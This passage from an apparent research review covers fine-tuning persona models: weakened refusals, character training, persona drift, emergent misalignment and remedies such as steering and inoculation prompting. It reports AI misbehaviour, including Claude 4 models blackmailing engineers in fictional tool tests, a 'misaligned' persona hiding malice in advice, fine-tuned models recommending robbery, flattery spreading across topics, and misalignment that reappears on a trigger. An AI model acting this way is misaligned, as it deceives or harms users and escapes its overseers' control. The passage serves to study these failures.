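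In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training weakened the refusals of larger models too, but by less. Qwen3-32B gave harmful replies to 2.1 percent of harmful requests before training and to between 13 and 22 percent in the versions whose refusals weakened. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 3.1 percent before training and 23 to 34 percent after training with LoRA. When Cao and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights, the range was 41 to 71 percent.

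### The models still recognize harm

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer recognize them, or it may recognize them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used each starting model's activations to train a probe, a simple classifier that tells harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied each probe unchanged to the model's fine-tuned versions.

At the last token of the user's request, the probe classified at least 97.7 percent of requests correctly in every version, even one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The activations changed at the last token before the reply, where the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 percent in the others. Evidently, the information that a request was harmful was still present in the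 weakened versions but had less effect when they began to answer.

If the same is true of persona models, a studio would not have to retrain Marta to recognize harmful requests. It could run the starting model's probe on her activations for each question and send a fixed refusal whenever the probe detects harm, which would protect players without further changing her voice. The studio would first have to test the probe on its own players' questions, because the probe was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources and none of the 138 models had been trained to play a character.

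## Trained personalities outside chat: Open Character Training and the email test

The characters in the 95-role study do little except talk. An assistant with a trained personality also writes documents and operates software, so chat questions alone can't show whether the personality carries over to that work.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) published a complete method for training such personalities and released the trained models, so other people could test them outside chat. Eleven personalities were trained separately into each of three small instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight of the personalities mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. The "loving" assistant cares for all living beings, the "flourishing"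 one tells hard truths for humanity's good, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

### From a list of traits to a personality

Each personality begins as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous personality includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution, and DPO then trains it to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. Some of the questions come from a general instruction set, and the researchers wrote or generated others to bring out particular traits.

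In the second stage, the small model produces its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama, for instance, expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

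Both stages use LoRA. The constitution never appears in the training examples, so the finished model shows its personality without a prompt. Lambert (2025), a co-author, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that imprinting a character is easy, but that it is difficult to make data that matches the developer's intentions, because data written to enforce a personality can go wrong in unexpected ways.

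To see what else the training changed, Maiya and colleagues offered each model pairs of traits, such as pedantic and supportive. The model chose one and answered a user in that manner without naming it, and a model judge then identified the trait. They calculated an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits from 25,000 such choices. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the models had acquired much the same preferences. Training also made models less likely to choose traits opposed to those in their constitutions. For example, the loving and flourishing models avoided arrogance, although their constitutions describe only the desired behavior.

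### Telling the model to drop the act

A personality that disappears when a user questions it would be of little use, so Open Character Training tested its models on 500 new questions, each with one of eight added instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." It compared the trained models with putting the constitution in the prompt and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes.

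For each starting model they trained a classifier, a small language model that reads a reply and decides which of the eleven personalities produced it. They report its accuracy as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the sarcastic model wrote 50 of the replies. The classifier labels 40 replies as sarcastic, and 30 of those labels are right. Precision is 0.75 (30/40), recall is 0.60 (30/50), and F1 is 0.67. The final score is the average F1 across the personalities. Random guessing among the eleven personalities would score about 0.09.

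Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained models were the easiest to recognize on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained in only the first.

Steering could also make replies incoherent. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic Llama produced a string of hyphenated words in capital letters. A model judge, GLM 4.5 Air, rated the fully trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94 percent of comparisons. However, it had also written the preferred replies for the first stage, so it may have favored writing like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that scoring with models may introduce bias and circularity.

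A high recognition score can reflect behavior that is undesirable in a product. Two of the eight instructions simply ask for a neutral reply, which a customer might reasonably want. An assistant that keeps joking after such a request scores well on this test even though it has ignored the user.

Another test put an out-of-character reply into the conversation. The starting model answered a question in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. The table shows how well the classifier recognized the personality in that second reply.

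| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After the first stage alone, models copied the bland manner of the previous reply more often than after both stages. One likely reason is that every example in the first stage had a single question and a single answer, whereas the second stage used ten-turn conversations, which are closer to a follow-up question. But the second stage also added about 8 million training tokens to the first stage's 6 million, and some of the gain may come from the extra training. Training a model on 8 million more tokens of single replies would help separate the two explanations.

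Qwen had the lowest score in both rows. Lambert reports that Qwen models' own personality is more rigid and harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's.

### A small loss of ability, with exceptions

Maiya and colleagues conclude that their training has little or no effect on general ability unless the personality calls for it. They tested three of the eleven personalities on five benchmarks. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, in percentage points, for the two benign personalities.

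| Model and personality | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Qwen, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |

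Most of these changes are small compared with the losses in earlier cases, and many could be due to chance. The flourishing Llama's MMLU score fell 3.3 points, from 67.4 to 64.1, but the standard errors of the two scores are 3.3 and 3.4 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.3² + 3.4²), or 4.7 points, which is larger than the drop. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions. Chance is also a less convincing explanation for Llama because all ten of its scores fell.

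Qwen's losses on TruthfulQA are much harder to dismiss. Its score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing personality and to 47.4 with the loving one, and each drop is about four times its standard error. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and Qwen got worse at this even with a personality built around telling hard truths. Qwen also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. A loving manner shouldn't improve that skill, so the training may have changed how well Qwen handles the test's format.

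Scores fell far more with the misaligned personality. Llama's MMLU score fell to 53.9, and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.2 to 41.9. The researchers suggest this may be by design, because the constitution encourages subtly misleading answers.

All five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, tests of this kind missed most of the damage from fine-tuning. The three personalities tested also did not include the impulsive assistant, which jumps to conclusions and seems the most likely to make mistakes in long calculations.

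### The same personality in an email

A follow-up experiment in 2026 used the released models and classifiers to test whether the personalities persist outside chat. It covered ten of the eleven personalities, omitting the misaligned one because its weights were not freely available.

The experimenters first repeated the chat test with 300 questions and no instructions to stop playing their personas. The classifiers recognized the fully trained models' personalities with F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma.

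The experimenters then gave the same models office-style tasks. A long system prompt described the working situation and listed the available software tools, and a user set a task. The model wrote commands and software returned simulated results until the model called the send_email tool. They passed only the body of that email to the classifier, choosing emails because free-form prose can show a personality.

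On the emails, the fully trained models scored between 0.29 and 0.55, far below their chat scores but above the starting models, which scored at about chance. Models with only the first stage of training scored 0.18 to 0.26, so the second stage helped here as well, although none of its examples involved using tools. Results varied widely between personalities.

The email test had the model both write an email and use tools, so an added experiment separated the two. It removed the material about tools from the system prompt and had the model draft the email in chat instead of sending it. Most of the gap came from the tool-using set-up, and a smaller part came from the email format. That set-up combines a longer prompt, several steps of work and a real command to send, and the experiment does not show which matters most.

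Tool use suppressed a trained character here, whereas in KuaiRP training a character damaged tool use. One would expect both results if a model learns its character and its tool use as habits for separate situations. An obvious remedy to try would be adding in-character examples of tool use to the training data. For example, a studio that wants Marta to send players letters through a game command would need examples in which she writes them in her own voice.

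### Should an email sound like the assistant?

The classifier was trained on chat replies, so emails are out-of-domain for it too, a risk with any automatic measure of character. It also has no label for neutral text, so it must assign every email one of the eleven personalities. A bland email lowers the score, and so does a sarcastic email that the classifier mislabels.

The drafting experiment partly answers this objection. The same classifier did much better on emails drafted in chat, so the email format alone doesn't make it fail. But the emails sent during tool tasks may have been shorter or drier, and therefore harder to classify. People could settle the question by reading a sample of both kinds without knowing which model wrote each email.

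A second objection is that the low scores may be a good result. An email usually goes out in the user's name, and a tenant who enjoys a sarcastic assistant may not want a sarcastic letter to the landlord. OpenAI takes this view of ChatGPT's selectable personalities, holding that an email draft, social media post or résumé should follow the user's instructions and the context, and need not match the chosen personality. By that standard, a neutral email is correct, and the personality that remains in the emails from Maiya and colleagues' models would be a flaw.

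But the models do not seem to have learned this rule. If they had, the emails they drafted in chat should have been about as neutral as the ones they sent, since both were written for a user. They may have become more restrained when the message would actually go out, but the training data contained no tool-using examples that could have taught them this. More likely, the unfamiliar set-up brought back the starting model's ordinary manner. In that case, a developer who wants neutral emails would be getting them by accident, and could lose them after changing the system prompt.

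The objection also applies better to manner than to values. An assistant trained to tell hard truths can reasonably write a plain email, but it should not mislead the recipient. A classifier that recognizes writing styles can't test whether it does.

### Preferences and values in tool-using tasks

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether a trained preference would carry over to new formats. They wanted models to be cautious with their own money to a precise degree, given by the utility function

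u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is a gain or loss in dollars. The function rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a second $100 adds less than the first. For a model that follows it, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38, and it should take a certain $40 instead. A 75 percent chance of $600 is worth about $138, and it should choose that gamble over a certain $5.

The researchers wrote constitutions describing this attitude and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, by on-policy self-distillation with the constitution in the teacher's prompt. The 960 training situations were open-ended and included no choices between two options with numerical probabilities. Comparison models were trained directly on such choices, for example by SFT on worked answers.

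The tests then changed the format in four ways, requiring the model to make its choice within a larger piece of work, act through a tool call, interpret probabilities given in words, or divide a budget without a menu. Averaged over these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the right option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the rivals. On Gemma, the rivals did as well or better. Scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within 1.5 points of the starting models' scores.

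The Qwen figures overstate typical performance because they come from the best of twelve constitutions. A cautious model can also score well for the wrong reason. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

Even so, these results are much better than those for the emails. Some of the training situations already put the model in the role of an agent, so the tool-using test was closer to what it had trained on. The test also required a decision that depended on the trained preference, whereas a model can finish an email without being funny. In all four models, statements in the constitution such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules that began with "Whenever" or "When".

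*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure outside chat. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests where the model used tools and faced an ethical dilemma. The researchers attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which was then mostly chat without tools.

Several kinds of training narrowed the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the replies also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, reduced it to about 1 percent, although the model used no tools in them. Without a final rewrite of each reply to fit Claude's constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

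Chat training can therefore affect how a model uses tools, at least when the examples convey general principles. Anthropic reports a related experiment in which two models were trained on different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned on identical chats about cheese preferences. Each model then expressed the values in its own documents when asked about unrelated subjects such as art and transportation. When training on such documents came first, fine-tuning on simple chats also improved behavior in complex tool-using tasks.

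Kutasov and colleagues also found an easier way to reduce misconduct in the tool-using tests. They added tool descriptions to existing chat exercises, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request, and misconduct fell substantially. A developer could easily do the same with a personality's training data. But these experiments concerned ethical conduct, and the effect may not be the same for a sarcastic or poetic voice.

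### Long conversations

A persona can also fade without any change of format. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds, prompting them to play characters such as Gaston and the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, while in others users asked for practical help, such as a four-day itinerary for Lyon or a shortbread recipe.

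The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined in both kinds of conversation, but faster when users wanted practical help. The researchers also used software to find word patterns that distinguished each character's replies from those of the same model without a persona. One of Gaston's patterns was the combination of "Gaston" and "fights". By the last round, there were 41 percent fewer such patterns. The models had gone back to their default behavior, so they also refused harmful requests more often. All the models lost some of the character, but larger ones lost less.

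The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within the models' context limits. *Persistent Personas?* suggests that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character. A 200-token description makes up 10 percent of a 2,000-token text, but 0.2 percent of a 100,000-token text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier research that gave the same explanation and found significant drift within eight rounds.

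A personality trained into the weights may well last longer than a prompted one, because it has no prompt to dilute. However, Maiya and colleagues' test had only two turns, and the ordinary Assistant, also a trained character, can drift. *The Assistant Axis* tracked how Assistant-like models' internal activity was over conversations of up to 15 turns. This activity moved far from the Assistant's usual range when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI, but stayed within it during coding and writing.

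*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did find drift in coding, but in far longer sessions. The researchers used real coding-agent sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that the question couldn't affect later work. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length.

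When asked for its favorite programming language, a model said after the filler text that it had no preferences, as it would in a new chat, but chose Python after the real session. Replies were scored from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after real work than after filler. The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily, which fits poorly with gradual dilution. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real working material in general, not the history of one project.

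*The Assistant Axis* measured internal activity while models were coding, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after models had done much more work. A model could stay businesslike while it codes and still answer differently when the subject changes.

Ding and colleagues restored the original manner in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected kind of answer. Their results with placebo exchanges suggested that the interruption itself may reset the model's style, regardless of the reminder's content. Such a reset could bring back the plain Assistant in a model prompted to play a character, but a model with a trained personality might return to that personality, as Maiya and colleagues' models usually did after one out-of-character reply.

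## Unsafe advice and flattery that spread to new topics

Fine-tuning can spread traits further than developers intended. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Before fine-tuning, the model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives this as an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad replies in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones.

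### How wrong answers change the character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested eight topics, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong reply to each. The team fine-tuned separate models on each kind of reply and asked them 44 questions that might bring out bad behavior. A model judge counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on wrong replies about any of the topics made the models misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct replies did not.

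Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Part of the reason may be that the obviously wrong data produced more absurd replies, which the judge set aside as incoherent. The result should still worry a studio that only skims Marta's training data, because subtle errors are the hardest to notice.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

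This supports the proposal by Marks and colleagues that training on a reply makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* similarly describes personas as sets of traits that occur together in pre-training text, so that training one trait can bring out the others.

Training a model to flatter seems to change fewer of its other traits. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), this training raised models' scores on other measures of misalignment by less than five percentage points. A Marta trained to flatter might therefore never recommend robbing a bank, but she could still flatter players on every subject they raise.

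### A straight line between two rates

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether how often a model shows a trait on its training topic predicts how often it shows that trait on other topics. They fine-tuned five instruction-following models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one model each from Llama-3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba. They trained each trait on one topic at a time.

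| Trait | Training topic | Other test topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | Medicine or extreme sports | The other training topic, cooking, cybersecurity, DIY, social advice |
| Flattery | Law or medicine | The other training topic, finance, security, sports |

In one unsafe example, a beginner asks which skateboard tricks to try first, and the reply recommends large flights of stairs without protective gear. In a flattering example, a user believes he should respond to a legal threat by sending the other side all the company's confidential information, and the reply tells him he is absolutely right.

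The judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, labelled each reply as showing the trait, not showing it, or too garbled to count. The researchers dropped any test in which a quarter or more of the replies were garbled. They also varied the learning rate and the LoRA rank. For the larger Qwen model, they varied the number of examples, the number of passes over the data, the batch size and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. The resulting models ranged from almost unchanged to almost always unsafe.

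The relation between the two rates is easier to see after a probit transform, which replaces a rate p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve's area below it. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. The transform stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where rates have little room to change. A rise from 50 to 60 percent becomes a step of 0.25, while a rise from 85 to 95 percent becomes 0.61.

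After this transform, the results for each pair of topics fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate),

where α is the intercept and β is the slope. To avoid infinite values at 0 and 100 percent, the researchers calculated each rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k of the n replies showed the trait. When they trained all the layers, one line fitted all five models well. For medical training and DIY questions, it accounted for 97 percent of the variation.

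### What changes the slope

LoRA rank and weight decay hardly changed the slope. In the larger Qwen model, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across weight-decay settings, and by no more than that between LoRA and training all the weights. Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved a model along the same line, so a lower learning rate reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by teaching the model less of it. For forgetting, by contrast, Joshi and colleagues found that a lower rate could protect old skills while the model still learned the new one.

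The choice of layers had a larger effect. For medical training and DIY questions, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table below shows what these slopes predict with an invented intercept of −0.8. For an in-domain rate of 80 percent, the first slope gives 0.63 × 0.84 − 0.8 = −0.27, and Φ(−0.27) is about 39 percent.

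| Unsafe replies in-domain | Predicted elsewhere, slope 0.63 | Predicted elsewhere, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 13% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 80% | 39% | 31% |
| 95% | 59% | 42% |

The lower slope predicts less spread only when the in-domain rate is above 50 percent. At 50 percent the probit is zero, so the slope makes no difference, and below that the lower slope predicts more spread. The two lines also have different intercepts, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared actual models whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50 percent, the median reduction was 28 points.

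Training all the layers is the more useful baseline because most developers do it. In the larger Qwen model, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training all of them for all ten pairs of topics, with a median difference of 0.28. The reason is unclear. Adding an unsafe direction to the model's activations worked best in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so where the model represents unsafe advice does not fully explain the effect of training late layers.

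Late-layer training could also limit the spread of traits a studio wants. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers again gave lower slopes, this time for accuracy on other kinds of text and in other languages. If a character's voice behaves the same way, training only Marta's last layers might confine both her bad advice and her sea-talk to galley topics.

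### Why flattery is harder to contain

Flattery spread to new topics about equally whether training changed the first layers or the last. In both cases, the out-of-domain rate roughly equaled the in-domain rate, so a model that flattered users on 80 percent of legal questions would do so on about 80 percent of financial ones. If Marta behaved the same way, training only her last layers would not stop her from flattering the player about his investments as well as his stew.

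The flattery topics may also have been more alike than the unsafe ones. All the flattery questions came from a single collection, and in both published training examples a user gives his name and states a mistaken belief. If the test questions follow the same pattern, the format stayed the same when the topic changed, and the model may have learned to agree with any belief stated that way. In Marta's training data, players offer her food and she praises it, so her flattery might spread less readily to a question about shares. Testing the models on flattery in a different format would help show whether the spread depends on format.

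### Predicting a model that was not in the study

A studio may want to predict how a trait will spread in a model other than these five. To test whether the lines could do this, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each one to four models and used it to predict the fifth. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the fifth model's average. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and seven of the 50 predictions for unsafe advice were worse than guessing the average.

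In percentage points, however, the errors for the two traits were similar, with a median typical error of 10.1 points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for flattery. R² also depends on how much the rates vary, and it can be very low for a model whose out-of-domain rate hardly changes. An error of ten points would still be larger than the eight-point difference between the two predictions in the 80 percent row of the table. A studio could use the line as a warning that a trait is likely to spread, but the line would often be too imprecise for choosing between two similar training runs.

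The rates also depend on what counts as unsafe. A judge labeled 25.4 percent of 547,156 replies to medical and DIY questions unsafe under the researchers' own instructions, and 4.3 percent under the stricter instructions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Much of what spread was therefore careless advice rather than open malice. Under the stricter instructions, the two rates still followed an approximate line, and early layers still gave steeper slopes.

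### Adding the trait during training

Another way to limit spread is to supply the unwanted trait artificially during training. Researchers can do this with a persona vector, the pattern of internal activity associated with a trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, build one by prompting a language model to write replies that show the trait and others that show its opposite. The vector, v, is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets, calculated as Liu and colleagues did for refusals.

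Subtracting the vector v from a model's activations as it writes can suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds v at one layer during fine-tuning, changing the activation h to h + εv, where ε sets the strength, and then removes it before anyone uses the model.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the starting model's activity in the flattery direction is 1, and Marta's training replies fit best when it is 3. Ordinary training raises the model's own activity to 3. If the software adds a vector that contributes 2 during training, the total is already 3, so training leaves the model's own activity at 1. If the vector contributes 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own activity to −1, and Marta flatters less than the starting model did once the software removes the vector.

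Grant and colleagues found a push of this kind at the start of training, but it explains only part of the protection. When they removed the part of the training signal that acts along the vector, steering still worked, but less well.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on flattery and hallucination (made-up facts) in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Without steering, fine-tuning on examples of each trait raised that trait's score to between 89 and 100 percent. The table gives the scores with the strongest steering they tried.

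| Model | Flattery | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Steering reduced flattery substantially in Llama but left much of it in the Qwen models. General knowledge barely changed, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 points as steering strength increased.

Steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3 to 4.4 percent in the smaller Qwen model. Training on made-up facts had probably weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have counteracted that damage. The flattery vector had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's rate on the same benchmark rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while results on a different safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be due to chance.

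### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction for the same purpose and needs no access to the model's internals. The developer trains the model with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, leaves the replies in the training examples unchanged, and removes the prompt after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model also used Spanish and capitals when answering questions on other subjects. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

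This is probably because the instruction already makes the Spanish replies likely, so the model doesn't have to learn to speak Spanish in general. For Marta, the studio might add an instruction such as "You flatter the player whatever he says" during training and remove it from the game. Ideally, she would learn the sailor's voice, which the instruction does not mention, without learning to flatter.

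Three experiments tested the same method on emergent misalignment, using data that taught models to write insecure code, to cheat on tasks, or to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three kinds of data had made models broadly misaligned, even though the unusual tastes were harmless. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training prevented most of this misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behavior.

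Tan and colleagues found that an instruction of similar form that did not mention insecure code gave no protection. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that bring out the behavior more strongly before training also protect better during training. A studio could therefore try several instructions on the model before training and choose the one that makes it flatter most.

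### Comparing the two methods

Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation on Qwen2.5-7B, using replies that showed moderate or extreme malice. They also trained the model on malicious replies written in capitals, to see whether each method would let it learn the capitals, which are harmless. They set the strengths so that both methods interfered with learning the capitals about equally. Each inoculation prompt was drawn at random from a set of three.

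| Measure | No protection | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice after moderately malicious data (0–100) | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Malice after extremely malicious data (0–100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Use of capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Both methods prevented most of the malice but also blocked about half of the capitals. Stronger settings almost eliminated the malice but blocked the capitals too. A studio that uses either method to stop Marta's flattery risks losing some of her voice as well.

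Neither method was better for every trait and model. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt lowered the flattery score from 94.1 to 5.6, averaged over nine different prompts. In Llama, the malice score was 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering. Steering was better at removing a trait the model already had. When the researchers trained an extremely malicious model further on malicious data, steering left it 61.0 points less malicious than training without protection, while the set of three prompts made a difference of only 0.7. Steering therefore looks more promising for a studio that inherits a Marta who already flatters everyone.

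### Bad behavior that waits for a cue

A model can pass ordinary tests after such a remedy and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when he said he was bored on a road trip.

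Some misalignment can also remain after further training on harmless data. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a model trained on insecure code back to a misalignment rate of zero. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 helpful chats and also got a rate near zero on ordinary questions. But the rate was about ten times higher when they asked for answers in a code template, though still only 0.41 percent.

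An inoculation prompt can itself become a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When they restored the instruction after training, 21.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the wrong training answers itself, and similar but harmless instructions no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own replies helped Qwen3-32B less.

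Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring the behavior back. In another experiment, an inoculated model sometimes adopted an unwanted persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation: prompts that bring back more of the behavior produce internal activity more like that produced by the inoculation prompt.

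*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defense against emergent misalignment, but acknowledges that the prompt's wording becomes a trigger. This could be a particular problem for persona models. If the studio trains Marta with its instruction about flattery added to her usual character prompt, the prompt in the game will differ only by that missing sentence, and may be similar enough to bring some of the flattery back. Inoculating her under a quite different prompt might reduce the risk, but could also make her voice harder to bring out in the game.

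### Characters that become cruder and less stable

Emergent misalignment may also damage a model's ability to play other characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Costa and Vicente tested four large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They compared each model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another on secure code. The original and fine-tuned models all played a range of characters and answered a questionnaire about moral values.

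The researchers used two measures. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the characters' average answers to a question, averaged over all the questions. Robustness is

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question),

so it is high when a character keeps giving the same answer. Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 55 percent and lowered robustness by 65 percent. With secure code, susceptibility stayed near its original level and robustness fell by less.

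Higher susceptibility means that the characters differ more from one another, which can look like an improvement even when training has turned them into caricatures. Suppose Marta and the bosun rate the importance of respect for authority from 0 to 5. If Marta averages 2 and the bosun 4, the standard deviation is 1. If training pushes those averages to the extremes of 0 and 5, the standard deviation rises to 2.5.

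In a later version of the paper with a slightly different set of models, Costa and Vicente (2026) observed this pattern directly. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19 percent of its answers originally, 73 percent after training on insecure code, and 48 percent after training on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, the internal activity produced by 1,000 character descriptions also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, most clearly in the last layers. None of the models showed a detectable loss of general knowledge, so an MMLU score would not have revealed the problem.

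In the later version, robustness fell by an average of 75 percent after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code. Most of the instability therefore came with narrow fine-tuning of any kind, whether or not the data was harmful. However, the secure version's answers usually moved by a single point on the scale, while the insecure version often showed larger changes.

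Questionnaires and coding data are very different from game conversations and galley talk, but a studio that uses one model for the whole crew still has reason to check the bosun after giving Marta new training, even if her new lines are harmless. It should do the same if it trains only the last layers to keep unsafe advice from spreading, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not test role-play, and Costa and Vicente found the clearest loss of variety between characters in those layers.

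## How to test a persona model outside its training data

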